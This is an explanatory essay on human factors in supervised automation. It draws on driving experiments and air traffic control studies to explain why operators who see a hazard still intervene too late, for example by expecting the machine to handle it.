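# Why operators who see a hazard may still fail to act in time

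## What it means to see a hazard and not intervene

Many machines now run automatically under human supervision. Drivers watch cars that steer themselves on motorways, pilots monitor autopilots, and technicians oversee furnaces and warehouse robots. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do. The supervisor's main duty is to notice hazards and intervene, for example by stopping the machine, steering it or taking over. Sometimes a supervisor sees a hazard and still does not intervene, or intervenes too late. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have found several reasons for this.

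Suppose a driverless tractor is ploughing a field that ends in a drainage ditch. Its supervisor sits in an office some kilometres away, with the tractor's camera picture on a screen and a stop button beside it. Since early morning the tractor has turned by itself at the end of every row, but on this row it does not slow down as it nears the ditch. The supervisor is looking at the picture but does not press the button, and eight seconds later the tractor is in the ditch.

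To save the tractor, she had to *perceive* the ditch and the tractor's speed. She had to *understand* from these that the tractor had passed the place where it normally begins its turn. She had to *project* where the front wheels would be in a few seconds. Then she had to *decide* that this called for the button, knowing that a needless stop would mean driving out to the field to restart the machine. She had to *reach the control*, which is easy if the button is under her hand and harder if it is in a window behind two others. She had to *act* by pressing it. Finally, the *machine had to respond*, which required the signal to arrive and the brakes to hold on wet soil.

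A failure at any one of these steps, such as a dead radio link, is enough to lose the tractor, even if her eyesight is excellent. The steps also share the time between when she can first see the hazard and the last moment an intervention would still work, so deciding slowly leaves less time for her to move her hand and for the brakes to work.

Real behaviour is less orderly than this. People often move a hand towards the control before they have decided what to do, and they look again after they have acted. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, describe a cycle in which a driver's awareness influences her decisions, her actions change the surroundings, and she then perceives those changes. The chain is still useful for asking which step failed in a particular rescue.

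### Situation awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* and has three levels. The lowest is perception of the relevant things around a person, within some stretch of space and time. The next is comprehension of what those things mean. The highest is projection of "their status in the near future".

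For the tractor's supervisor, perception means noticing the ditch, the tractor and the speed reading. Comprehension means recognizing that the turn is late. Projection means expecting the wheels to go over the edge in eight seconds. Each level depends on the ones below it, but a person can perceive everything on the screen, understand it, and still be wrong about what happens next.

Endsley's definition of situation awareness does not include deciding or acting, so someone can have complete situation awareness and still do nothing. Experiments on awareness therefore do not necessarily show anything about intervention, even when participants are monitoring vehicles for hazards. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had eighteen people monitor a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone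 while up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres per second. Depending on the trial, participants had camera pictures, a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger, or both. Their awareness scores were lower for the drone, where danger could come from fourteen positions at three heights, than for the car, where it could come from eight positions at a single height. The vest raised the scores, with or without the pictures, and did not increase the workload participants reported.

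These findings are useful for designing a control room, but the participants only observed and reported. They had no brake, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many of them would have used one, or how soon. Wang and colleagues treat poor awareness as something that delays detection and weakens intervention, which is plausible, but it does not follow that good awareness leads people to intervene.

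### Supervised automation and its degrees

The tractor is supervised automation. It does the task but relies on a person to watch and correct it throughout. Cars with driver assistance work the same way. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the car helps with speed and steering while the driver stays attentive, because the system has known limits. Its sensors may miss a pedestrian crossing a highway or an object in the lane. Under *unsupervised* automation, the driver may attend to something else, and the system gives a conspicuous alert when she has to take the wheel again.

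A supervised system may also give an alert, but the driver cannot count on one. If the system does not detect the object in the lane, it cannot warn her, and she has to realize on her own that she needs to act. Pipkorn and colleagues call this an unprompted response. The tractor's supervisor, who heard no alarm, was in the same situation.

They also distinguish a system limitation from a silent failure. A limitation is something the manufacturer has declared, often in the manual, such as a tractor's inability to detect ditches. A silent failure is a fault that gives no sign of itself, such as a ditch sensor that has stopped working. The two would look identical on the supervisor's screen, but reading the manual beforehand could have warned her only about the limitation.

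Machines also differ in how much they do before a person has any say. The best-known scale for this goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose work on the subject includes a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of air traffic control, reproduce a version with ten levels. In slightly simplified wording:

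1. The machine gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The machine lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It puts forward one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports afterwards if the person asks.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether the person gets a report.
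10. It selects and carries out every action, and the person has no say.

For the present subject the important step is the one from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, a supervisor who dislikes the machine's proposal can block it by doing nothing at all, because the machine waits for her approval. At level 6 doing nothing amounts to consent. From level 7 upwards the machine has already acted by the time she hears of it, so that intervening means halting or undoing something, and at levels 8 and 9 she may not hear of it at all. Level 10 leaves no room for intervention. So the failure to act on a visible hazard is mostly a problem of levels 6 to 9, where a passive supervisor leaves the machine running. (Even at the lower levels doing nothing is only safe if the surroundings hold still, which a tractor already rolling towards a ditch does not.)

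The scale fits best when a machine makes separate decisions, such as whether to send an aircraft on a new heading. A tractor constantly makes small steering corrections, and it would be absurd to offer its supervisor a veto on each one. The ploughing tractor is somewhere near level 7, since it steers and turns on its own and the camera shows the supervisor the result.

Dekker and Woods's more serious complaint is that the list sets out how deeply a supervisor can be involved, but not how she should decide whether and when to step in, or when to back off. They argue that descriptions of supervisory work tend to assume that she already knows which deviations to look for and that the evidence for them is unambiguous. Neither assumption is likely to be true in difficult cases.

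They add a distinction that the older literature had blurred. An *anomaly* is a departure of the supervised process from what is normal or expected. An *exception* is a judgment that whoever is handling the anomaly is not handling it well enough, or soon won't be. In their setting, the process is air traffic, and flight crews handle the anomalies. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but there is an exception only if the crews are not sorting it out. The same distinction applies when a machine does the handling. Anyone watching the screen can see that the tractor's late turn is an anomaly, but the screen may not show whether the tractor's controller is about to correct it.

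### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe a disengaged supervisor as "out of the loop". Merat and colleagues trace the phrase back at least to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, in which a computer could direct aircraft while the human controller stayed out of the loop. Since then, some writers have used it to mean that a driver has taken her hands off the wheel, and others to mean that she has stopped paying attention to the road.

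Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, proposed definitions that distinguish physical control from monitoring. A driver is *in the loop* if she physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation. She is *on the loop* if the automation has physical control and she is monitoring. She is *out of the loop* if she is not monitoring, whether or not she has physical control. A daydreaming driver in an ordinary car is therefore out of the loop even with both hands on the wheel. The group regards these states as regions on a continuum of engagement, with no sharp borders.

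A remote supervisor can at best be on the loop until she takes over, and whether she is depends on what counts as monitoring. Merat and colleagues write that monitoring requires both attending to the road and understanding how the situation will develop, where the situation can include what the automation is doing. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly measured monitoring by tracking where drivers look, because that is easy to do. A driver who looks at the road without understanding how the situation will develop can therefore be counted as monitoring.

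### Three neighbouring failures

A supervisor can let a machine crash without seeing the hazard, most simply by not looking. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* describes the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian while the backup driver was watching television on her phone. She failed to perceive the hazard, so how she weighed the evidence or whether her brake worked has little relevance.

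Looking without noticing is harder to spot from outside. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, people who supervise automation lose awareness when they do other things, such as using the car's entertainment system, and also unintentionally, because minds wander during monotonous tasks. A tractor supervisor in her fifth hour of watching furrows may look at a ditch while thinking about dinner. An eye-tracker would score her as attentive even though she has not noticed the ditch. If someone blocked her view and asked what was ahead of the tractor, she might not be able to answer.

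An operator can also fail at the last step, by acting promptly but wrongly. Suppose the supervisor has two tractors on her screen, sees at once that one of them is going to miss its turn, and within a second stops the other one. Her awareness and decision were good, but she made an error in execution, so the remedy is probably a better layout of buttons.

Real accidents do not always fit neatly into one category. A supervisor may look away for ten seconds, look back, and see the ditch with one second left. She saw the hazard and failed to stop the tractor, but this is best classed as a case of not looking, because she saw the ditch too late. Or she may press the stop button when the tractor can no longer stop in time and only a sharp turn would save it. If stopping would have worked three seconds earlier, the case belongs with seeing and not intervening in time, even though it looks like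 a wrong action, because the problem was the delay.

### A hard case

Now suppose the supervisor is wide awake, is looking at the ditch, and has noticed that the turn is late. She does not press the button because she expects the tractor to turn, as it has on every row since morning. Does she have situation awareness?

By Endsley's definition, the operator does not have situation awareness. She perceives the ditch and the tractor, and she understands most of what she sees, since she knows what a ditch is and that the tractor is close to it. But she fails at projection, because she expects the tractor to be heading back across the field in five seconds, when it will be in the ditch. On a strict reading of Merat and colleagues, she is not properly on the loop either, because she does not understand how the situation will develop.

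She would probably not report any of this. Wang and colleagues measured awareness with a questionnaire in which participants rate their own understanding of the situation after each trial, and they cite a comparison in which such ratings were more closely related to people's confidence than to their knowledge. A supervisor who is sure that the tractor will turn is likely to rate her understanding as high. A method that freezes the simulation and asks factual questions is more likely to catch the error, if one of the questions is about what the machine will do next.

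Strictly speaking, she has not seen that the tractor is in danger, so there is some reason to class her mistake with the wandering mind, as a failure of awareness. But her picture of the field is accurate, and if someone asked her what would happen if the tractor kept straight on, she would answer correctly and without delay. She is wrong only about whether the machine will keep straight on.

The usual safeguards against inattention are to keep the supervisor's eyes on the scene, keep her alert, and tell her beforehand what the machine cannot do. Here she was looking, she was awake, and we can suppose that she had read the page in the manual about ditches. Another reminder to watch the screen would have had no effect because she was already watching it. The same failure occurred in test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018),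 where 21 of 76 drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits. In an expectation mismatch, as this failure is called, the supervisor sees the hazard but expects the machine to deal with it, and the machine does not.

An operator who misunderstands a hazard can look the same from the outside as one who fully understands it. Suppose one supervisor watches a tractor head toward a ditch and doesn't press the stop button because she misjudges what the tractor can do. Another correctly predicts that it will go into the ditch, but doesn't press the button because she believes only the farm manager may stop a machine. A video would show both women looking at the ditch with their hands still, but the first needs a more accurate understanding of what the tractor can do, while the second needs permission to stop it.

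## Seeing the hazard but expecting the machine to handle it

If a supervisor is mistaken about what her machine can do, the obvious remedy is to tell her. Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested this and several other remedies in the test-track experiments mentioned above. Each of 106 drivers rode in a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another car for half an hour. Then an obstacle appeared in the lane, and 76 of the drivers had to avoid it themselves because the car would not.

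### The Volvo test-track experiments

The track, AstaZero near Gothenburg, resembles a rural road through forest. A robot drove the lead car at 70 km/h, slowing to about 50 in some bends, and there was no other traffic. The test car steered itself and kept a constant distance behind the lead car. Two members of the research team sat in the back, one as a safety driver, and spoke to the participant only to ask for ratings, such as how sleepy she felt.

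After thirty minutes the road went over a crest and through a bend, from which the driver could see something standing in her lane. It was either an inflatable imitation of a car or a filled garbage bag. Victor and colleagues put this first view 14 seconds before the test car would reach the obstacle, though a later analysis of the same drives puts it at 11. The road then straightened and the lead car hid the obstacle again. About three seconds before the test car would hit it, the lead car swerved around it, leaving the driver with a clear view from some 60 metres away. She could override the automation at any time by steering or braking. (How three seconds compares with the time a car needs to stop is a matter for the section on time.)

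Thirty of the drivers had very little preparation. The researchers told them that the car could drive itself for the whole route, but that they should supervise it and could override it. Nothing reminded them to watch the road. For this group alone, the car braked by itself two seconds before impact, so none of them crashed. All thirty looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and eleven looked away for more than eight. The longest glance, at the middle of the steering wheel, lasted 39.6 seconds. One participant had fallen asleep by the time the obstacle appeared, and afterwards pressed the accelerator when the test leader asked them to brake. Only one of the thirty steered before the automatic braking began.

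These were largely failures to look, which the researchers then tried to prevent. Sixteen other drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. A message also appeared behind the steering wheel if they looked away for 3.4 seconds or looked mostly elsewhere for twelve. The messages worked, and nobody in this group looked away for as long as eight seconds. But this time the car did not respond to the obstacle, a garbage bag, and five of the sixteen drove into it. All five watched the road throughout the last five seconds before impact, but none of them touched the steering wheel in the last fifteen. All eleven drivers who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel.

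The remaining sixty drivers attended a half-hour class, typically about a week before their drive. It told them that the car did not detect objects on the road, and it went through a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around one. They had attention reminders as well. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel, with a message after five seconds without contact and a sound after ten. Sixteen of the sixty crashed. The crashes among all 76 drivers were spread as follows:

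| Preparation | Obstacle | Hands-on-wheel rule | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

None of the differences between these groups reached statistical significance. Together they make up the 21 crashes mentioned earlier, a rate of 28%.

In the experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed despite the manual, the class and the reminders. These measures may still have prevented many crashes. The experiments can't show whether they did, because the car braked for the thirty unprepared drivers, which leaves no crash rate without instruction and reminders for comparison.

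In interviews, the drivers who crashed mostly talked about the car. One had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do it. Eleven of the sixteen who had attended the class said they realized too late that they had to act, and one remembered thinking "no it might handle this". When asked why they trusted the car, several said it had kept its lane and its distance without a mistake during the drive. One reasoned, understandably, that a car that had been braking behind the lead car all along would surely brake for an obstacle. But following a moving car and detecting an object on the road are different abilities, and those who attended the class had been told that the car could not detect such objects.

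Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained while using a system can override what people learned about it beforehand. The drivers had spent half an hour in class, in most cases days earlier, hearing what the car could not do, but they had just spent another half hour watching it do everything right.

### From surprise to steering

The crash counts do not show at which step the drivers failed, so Pipkorn and colleagues went through the videos of the 76 drivers frame by frame. They recorded when each driver first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel, and began to steer, and they took the moment of braking from the pedal signal. A surprise reaction could be a change of expression, or a driver stretching her neck to see further down the road. Surprise is an imperfect sign that a driver has noticed an obstacle, but it is better evidence than the direction of her eyes.

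After the drive, participants had rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the car to handle the situation. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 who gave high ratings with the 26 who gave low ones, leaving out four in the middle. The times are medians, in seconds before reaching the obstacle:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise reaction | 7.57 | 7.34 |
| Hand on wheel (drivers who began with hands off) | 1.23 | 2.40 |
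| Start of steering | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| Crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |

The trusting drivers showed surprise as early as the others, but they took hold of the wheel more than a second later than the others and steered 0.8 seconds later. Every driver who crashed was in the trusting group. If these drivers had been slower to notice the obstacle, their surprise should have come later too. This is probably the best evidence from the Volvo track that people can see a hazard in good time and still leave it to the machine.

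Within the high-trust group, 25 drivers avoided the obstacle and 21 did not. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided it. The difference had a p-value of 0.028, above the study's threshold of 0.01, which was set to account for multiple comparisons. The difference may be due to chance, but late noticing may have contributed to some crashes.

A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Keeping hands on the wheel did not help. Of the thirty drivers required to do so, 28 were already holding the wheel 13.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. Their median steering time was still only 1.31 seconds before the obstacle, against 1.58 seconds for comparable drivers without the rule, a difference well within chance. The delay evidently did not come from reaching for the wheel.

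Pipkorn and colleagues also report a separate analysis of the interviews, led by their colleague Pär Gustavsson. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. The figure for the other drivers is unclear. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of them "did expect or were uncertain about an intervention", but they present this as a contrast with the drivers who crashed, so a "not" may be missing. Either way, expecting the car to act does not always lead to a crash, since most of the high-trust drivers avoided one.

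### An explanation from predictive processing

To explain why someone who looks surprised seven seconds before an obstacle would wait until the last second to steer, Pipkorn and colleagues draw on *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018), which applies a neuroscience theory called predictive processing to driving. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses are about to register and responds to the difference between the prediction and what actually arrives, called the *prediction error*. A person can remove this error by changing her prediction, which corresponds to perception, or by acting so that what she senses comes to match the prediction. On the traditional view, by contrast, information travels from the senses through thought to action, much like the chain of steps for stopping the tractor.

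Engström and colleagues give the example of a driver following another car on an otherwise empty highway. She predicts that the car ahead will stay the same size in her field of view. If it slows down, its image expands, which researchers call *looming*. She can accept that the gap is closing, brake until the expansion stops, or do both. She also makes predictions at several levels. For example, her belief that the cars are approaching an intersection affects how much she expects the car ahead to slow.

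Now suppose her car is driving itself and she believes it will brake for obstacles. She then predicts some looming, followed by braking. When an obstacle begins to expand in front of her, it roughly matches her prediction, so she has no reason to act. The error arises only when the car does not brake, and by then the obstacle is close. A driver who does not expect the car to brake has a reason to act from the start. In support of this, Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which the car ahead braked. Some drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which normally slows down for the car ahead but had failed without warning. They braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to slow down by itself.

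The trusting drivers on the Volvo track may have tolerated about three times as much looming as the low-trust drivers before they steered. An obstacle of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of roughly *w/d* in the driver's view. At a constant approach speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv/d²*, which equals *w/(vt²)* when *t* seconds remain before impact. The median low-trust driver began to steer with 1.91 seconds left and the median high-trust driver with 1.10. For obstacles of the same width approached at the same speed, the ratio of the two rates is (1.91/1.10)², or about 3. This figure is rough because it ignores the delay between deciding to steer and steering.

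The formula also shows why waiting is dangerous. The rate of expansion a little more than doubles between three and two seconds before impact, then quadruples over the next second. A driver waiting to see whether the car will brake therefore gets the strongest visual evidence that it won't when she has the least time to act on it.

The theory less easily explains the 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the obstacle, since they presumably expected the car to act too. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still predicting, moment by moment, how the view ahead would expand, while those who crashed were only following the general course of the drive. They also suggest that trusting drivers accumulate the evidence from looming more slowly, which would produce much the same delays. Both ideas are reasonable, but one experiment gives little support to a theory that can explain either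 outcome by adding an assumption. Victor and colleagues favour the predictive account but write that it remains to be tested.

Pipkorn and colleagues propose testing whether drivers who are warned earlier also respond earlier. That would be useful to know, but almost any theory of driving would predict an earlier response. The simpler claim that drivers waited because they expected the car to act does not depend on this theory of the brain.

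### Could something else explain the crashes?

All the participants worked for Volvo, so they may well have been more inclined than other drivers to trust its cars. The researchers excluded test drivers and anyone whose job involved developing automated driving, but the remaining employees could still have had this bias. It would mainly affect estimates of how often other drivers would fail in the same way. It does not explain why participants who trusted the car steered later than sceptical ones, even though both groups showed surprise at the same time.

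The safety driver is a more serious problem. Participants knew they were in an experiment on a closed track, with members of the research team in the back seat. A few of those who crashed into the bag said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual said they had actively decided not to intervene. These drivers may have been relying on the researchers, rather than the car, to keep them safe. Most of the drivers' explanations were about the car, but the 28% still should not be taken as an estimate for public roads. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how often the same thing would happen there. A more realistic test would expose people to a real risk of crashing.

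Among the drivers who had attended the class, eight of thirty hit the garbage bag and eight of thirty hit the car. Some may have judged the bag harmless and preferred running it over to swerving, but if this were the main explanation, fewer drivers should have hit the car than the bag.

The equal totals conceal a difference, however. Every driver who avoided an obstacle did so by steering, and Pipkorn and colleagues report that 25 of the thirty who met the bag steered, as did 29 of the thirty who met the car. It follows that five of the eight who hit the bag never steered at all, while seven of the eight who hit the car steered too late. Some drivers may indeed have judged the bag not worth avoiding. That explanation fits the car crashes poorly, even allowing for the fact that the car was a balloon. (With thirty drivers per obstacle, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference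 in crash rates.)

The researchers asked drivers about trust after the event, which may have affected their answers. A driver who has just hit something has a motive to say she trusted the car, since this shifts part of the blame, and one who has just swerved around it may infer that she did not trust the car much. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as cause and effect. It is at least clear that the drivers were not simply rating the car's performance, because those who crashed gave it an average of 6.2 out of 7 just after it had failed, while the others gave it 3.8. Ratings from before the event would be more convincing, as would an experiment that deliberately raised or lowered trust. Pipkorn and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, which found more collisions when trust was high.

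The strongest reason to doubt that expectation alone explains the crashes is where the drivers had looked earlier. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined drivers' glances during the half hour before the obstacle appeared. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary of the results, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Staring fixedly at the centre of the road and responding slowly to attention reminders were also associated with crashing.

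There were also signs of inattention close to the crash. Among the drivers who had attended the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Six of those who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the lead car swerved, and a seventh was unsure, although all seven had been facing it when it first came into view. They seem to have looked without noticing. Victor and colleagues consider this possibility, but argue that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly.

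A driver can both expect the car to brake and notice the obstacle late. Someone who trusts the car has less reason to watch the road, so she may notice an obstacle later and have less time to find out that the car isn't going to brake. Inattention cannot explain everything, because all but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, and some in the high-trust group showed early surprise reactions. Some of the 21 crashes seem to have resulted only from the mistaken expectation that the car would act, while others seem to have begun with late noticing. The published figures do not show how many there were of each.

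### Later studies of looking and acting

Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation travelled further before they reacted to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian coming out from behind a sign. Yet they rated their own situation awareness higher than the people driving themselves did. George Nasser, the lead researcher, explains that drivers monitor less as their trust in the vehicle grows.

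He may be right, but the distance a driver covers before reacting depends partly on how long she spends deciding. A driver who saw the pedestrian at once and waited for the car to brake would get the same score as one who was slow to see the pedestrian. Downes's article, which is the university's own account, gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is also hard to tell how strong the evidence is.

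In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) examined looking and acting separately, using the driving simulator at Leeds. Level 2 is the industry's term for supervised automation in cars. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town four times, wearing glasses that tracked their eyes. They drove manually twice, and in the other two drives the car steered itself while they kept their hands off the wheel. Each drive included three events that became real hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and three that looked similar but did not become hazards, such as a pedestrian stopping at the kerb.

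Participants first looked at the real hazards about equally early whether they were driving manually or supervising the automation. With automation, however, they began to brake or steer about 1.0 second later for a pedestrian from the left, 0.6 seconds later for one from the right, and 1.0 second later for an oncoming car that turned across their path. For the pedestrian from the left, manual drivers typically acted half a second before the event became a hazard, while those supervising the automation acted 0.4 seconds after it did.

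This looks like the result from the Volvo track, but the cause may be different. Lee and colleagues told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. If participants believed this, they had no reason to wait for the car to act. But they had other reasons to be slow. Their hands were off the wheel, and any braking or steering switched off the automation, which they had been told to keep on as much as possible. A manual driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian will cross can ease off the accelerator with little downside. Consistent with this, manual drivers were also more likely to react to the pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. A delay between looking and acting is therefore not enough to diagnose an expectation mismatch without knowing what the person expected.

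In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) manipulated what drivers expected of a car's steering system. Working for the US road safety agency, they recruited 96 people from around Blacksburg, Virginia, rather than a car maker's staff. The system had a weaker and a stronger setting. The researchers told some participants that it would handle most highway curves and others that it might have difficulty with them. The description matched the setting in half of the combinations and overstated or understated the system's ability in the other half.

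Participants drove 36 miles on public roads, then back and forth on a test track at 40 miles per hour, sometimes while texting or watching a video. On the seventh run, they faced one of two unexpected events. For some, the safety driver used a concealed steering wheel in the back to move the car across the lane marking. For the rest, the car in front swerved aside to reveal another car braking hard from 40 to 20 miles per hour.

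On public roads, people who had heard the flattering description were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of the car's actual ability. But neither the description nor the car's ability significantly affected how long it took to resolve the surprise event. In thirteen cases the participant had not reacted after six seconds, and the experimenter stepped in. Several participants who were watching the road did not brake for the slow car because, they explained, they wanted to "see what the car would do".

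These people relied on adaptive cruise control that was able to slow down for the vehicle ahead, and did, so it would be wrong to count them as failures alongside the Volvo drivers. Still, they behaved much like the drivers who crashed at AstaZero. Drivers in both cases had a clear view of an obstacle and waited to find out whether the car would deal with it, which they could not tell from the driver's seat until it braked or failed to.

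The absence of a training effect on response times is also weaker evidence than it seems. The descriptions were about steering, while the braking car tested speed control, so even participants who believed them had learned little that was relevant. The researchers also timed each event until it was over, so when the cruise control slowed the participant's car, the response time partly measured the car's behavior.

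### Which remedies changed what drivers did

Reminders reliably got people to look at the road and hold the wheel. Whether holding the wheel improves interventions seems to depend on the hazard. It made no difference with a stationary obstacle, but Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which cars silently drifted out of their lane. Drivers who ignored attention reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel, and more of them intervened successfully. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people responded faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with them off. One plausible reason is that drivers holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way and resist without thinking much about it. When the car is heading straight for a stationary obstacle such as a garbage bag, the wheel doesn't turn, so they have no movement to resist.

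Experiencing a failure may change behavior more than hearing about one. After the surprise event, the Virginia participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, and paid less attention to their texts and videos, whichever description they had heard. Their stated trust in the car did not fall significantly. Nobody knows whether they would also have intervened sooner in a second surprise event, because the study did not include one, and Russell and colleagues had told them it would not.

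One group at Volvo, the sixteen drivers who had read the manual, met two failures in the same drive. Fifteen minutes before they came to the garbage bag, their car drifted slowly into the neighbouring lane. Six of them let it drift, and after 8 to 18 seconds it steered itself back. Five of the sixteen later hit the bag. There was no comparison group without the drift, so the drift may have helped some of them. But seeing the car return unaided could also teach a driver that it corrects its own mistakes, when she needs to learn not to rely on that.

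Another approach is to show the driver what the machine has detected, so that she can tell when it has missed something. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people in a driving simulator that overlaid images on the road ahead. One version drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path, and a third did both. A comparison group saw neither. Each participant encountered six silent failures. If the car missed a pedestrian, no box appeared around him, or the planned path ran straight through him.

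The boxes raised participants' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.6 points compared with the group without a display. Showing the planned path raised trust, with or without the boxes. The display by itself had no statistically significant effect on whether people took over, which they did in 186 of 218 failures. Daylight and a clearly visible hazard made much more difference. People who reported better awareness were more likely to take over, though the strength of this relationship varied between displays. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a display can help indirectly, by improving awareness.

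That may be so, but participants rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over in time. With twelve people per version, the experiment also had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Participants had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six more, so they had good reason to expect failures. The Volvo drivers, by contrast, met the obstacle after half an hour in which trusting the car had nearly always worked. People in that position might find a display more useful, or they might stop looking at it, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

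Wang and colleagues' participants trusted the car more when a display showed its intentions, even though the test was made up of failures. Trust did not predict whether they took over, so there is no sign that the increase did harm. But every driver who crashed on the Volvo track had reported high trust, and it would be a mistake for designers to treat higher trust as evidence that a display is working.

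Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that she is driving and the car is only assisting. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane keeping might help, because a driver who occasionally has to correct the steering is likely to trust the system less. But they also note that people who trust a system too little tend to switch it off.

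## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to step in

A supervisor who doubts the machine may still hold back, and she may be right to. Suppose the tractor has turned late twice this morning, both times just before the ditch. When it is late again, she isn't sure it will turn in time, but she thinks it probably will, and she knows that stopping it means driving out to the field. Her *decision threshold* is how probable trouble must seem before she stops it.

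If the tractor's supervisor waits two more seconds, she will see whether the front wheels have started to turn, but by then there may be too little room left to stop. Theorists have recognized this trade-off between evidence and time since the 1970s. Dekker and Woods studied how professionals deal with it when, like the supervisor, they can see an anomaly but must still judge whether it is an exception.

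### Air traffic controllers and a silent aircraft

In the 1990s, planners in the United States and Europe wanted to let flight crews choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would step in only when crews could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too crowded. This is management by exception, an idea that Dekker and Woods trace to early writers on factory management. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that an assistant should go through all the reports first and point out the exceptions to the manager. Later plans for automated systems gave the assistant's job to a computer.

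No such air traffic system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods had practitioners act out incidents in an imagined one. The participants were four working controllers with nearly fourteen years' experience on average, a pilot, and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground. They studied mocked-up pages from future handbooks, then gathered around a picture of a future radar screen. It showed two crossing streams of traffic, and one aircraft had begun to broadcast the code for a radio failure. Its crew had announced that they were starting to climb just before the radio and altitude reporting failed, so nobody could tell how high the aircraft was. It was heading for its home base, but the crew might prefer to land somewhere nearer.

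The group first tried to work out what the aircraft would do. One controller expected it to go to the nearest suitable airport. Another expected it to fly to the point where its approach began and wait there, but the pilot did not believe it would. Procedures for radio failure existed, but they only indicated what a crew might do. Someone suggested asking the airline, which might be receiving engine data that showed whether the aircraft was climbing, but others thought this would take too much coordination.

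They also failed to choose an intervention. One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that taking over so many at once would be "a mad scramble", and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. If every crew had to announce its manoeuvres in advance, the messages would overwhelm a controller already dealing with an emergency. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed together, which one participant thought could make things worse. A general warning would do little good when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

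One controller asked whether they had to do anything. Another said the incoming crews would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays. This was optimistic because, in the scenario, the aircraft's altitude and collision-avoidance equipment might have been faulty.

The group never agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to involve, or how much authority to take from their crews. Dekker and Woods argue that these choices depend on one another, which puts the controller in what they call a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify because he does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so he has to restrict many of them. This slows traffic, adds to his own work, and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. If he waits, he learns which aircraft matter, but intervention is then hard to carry out because he has time to give detailed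 instructions to only a few.

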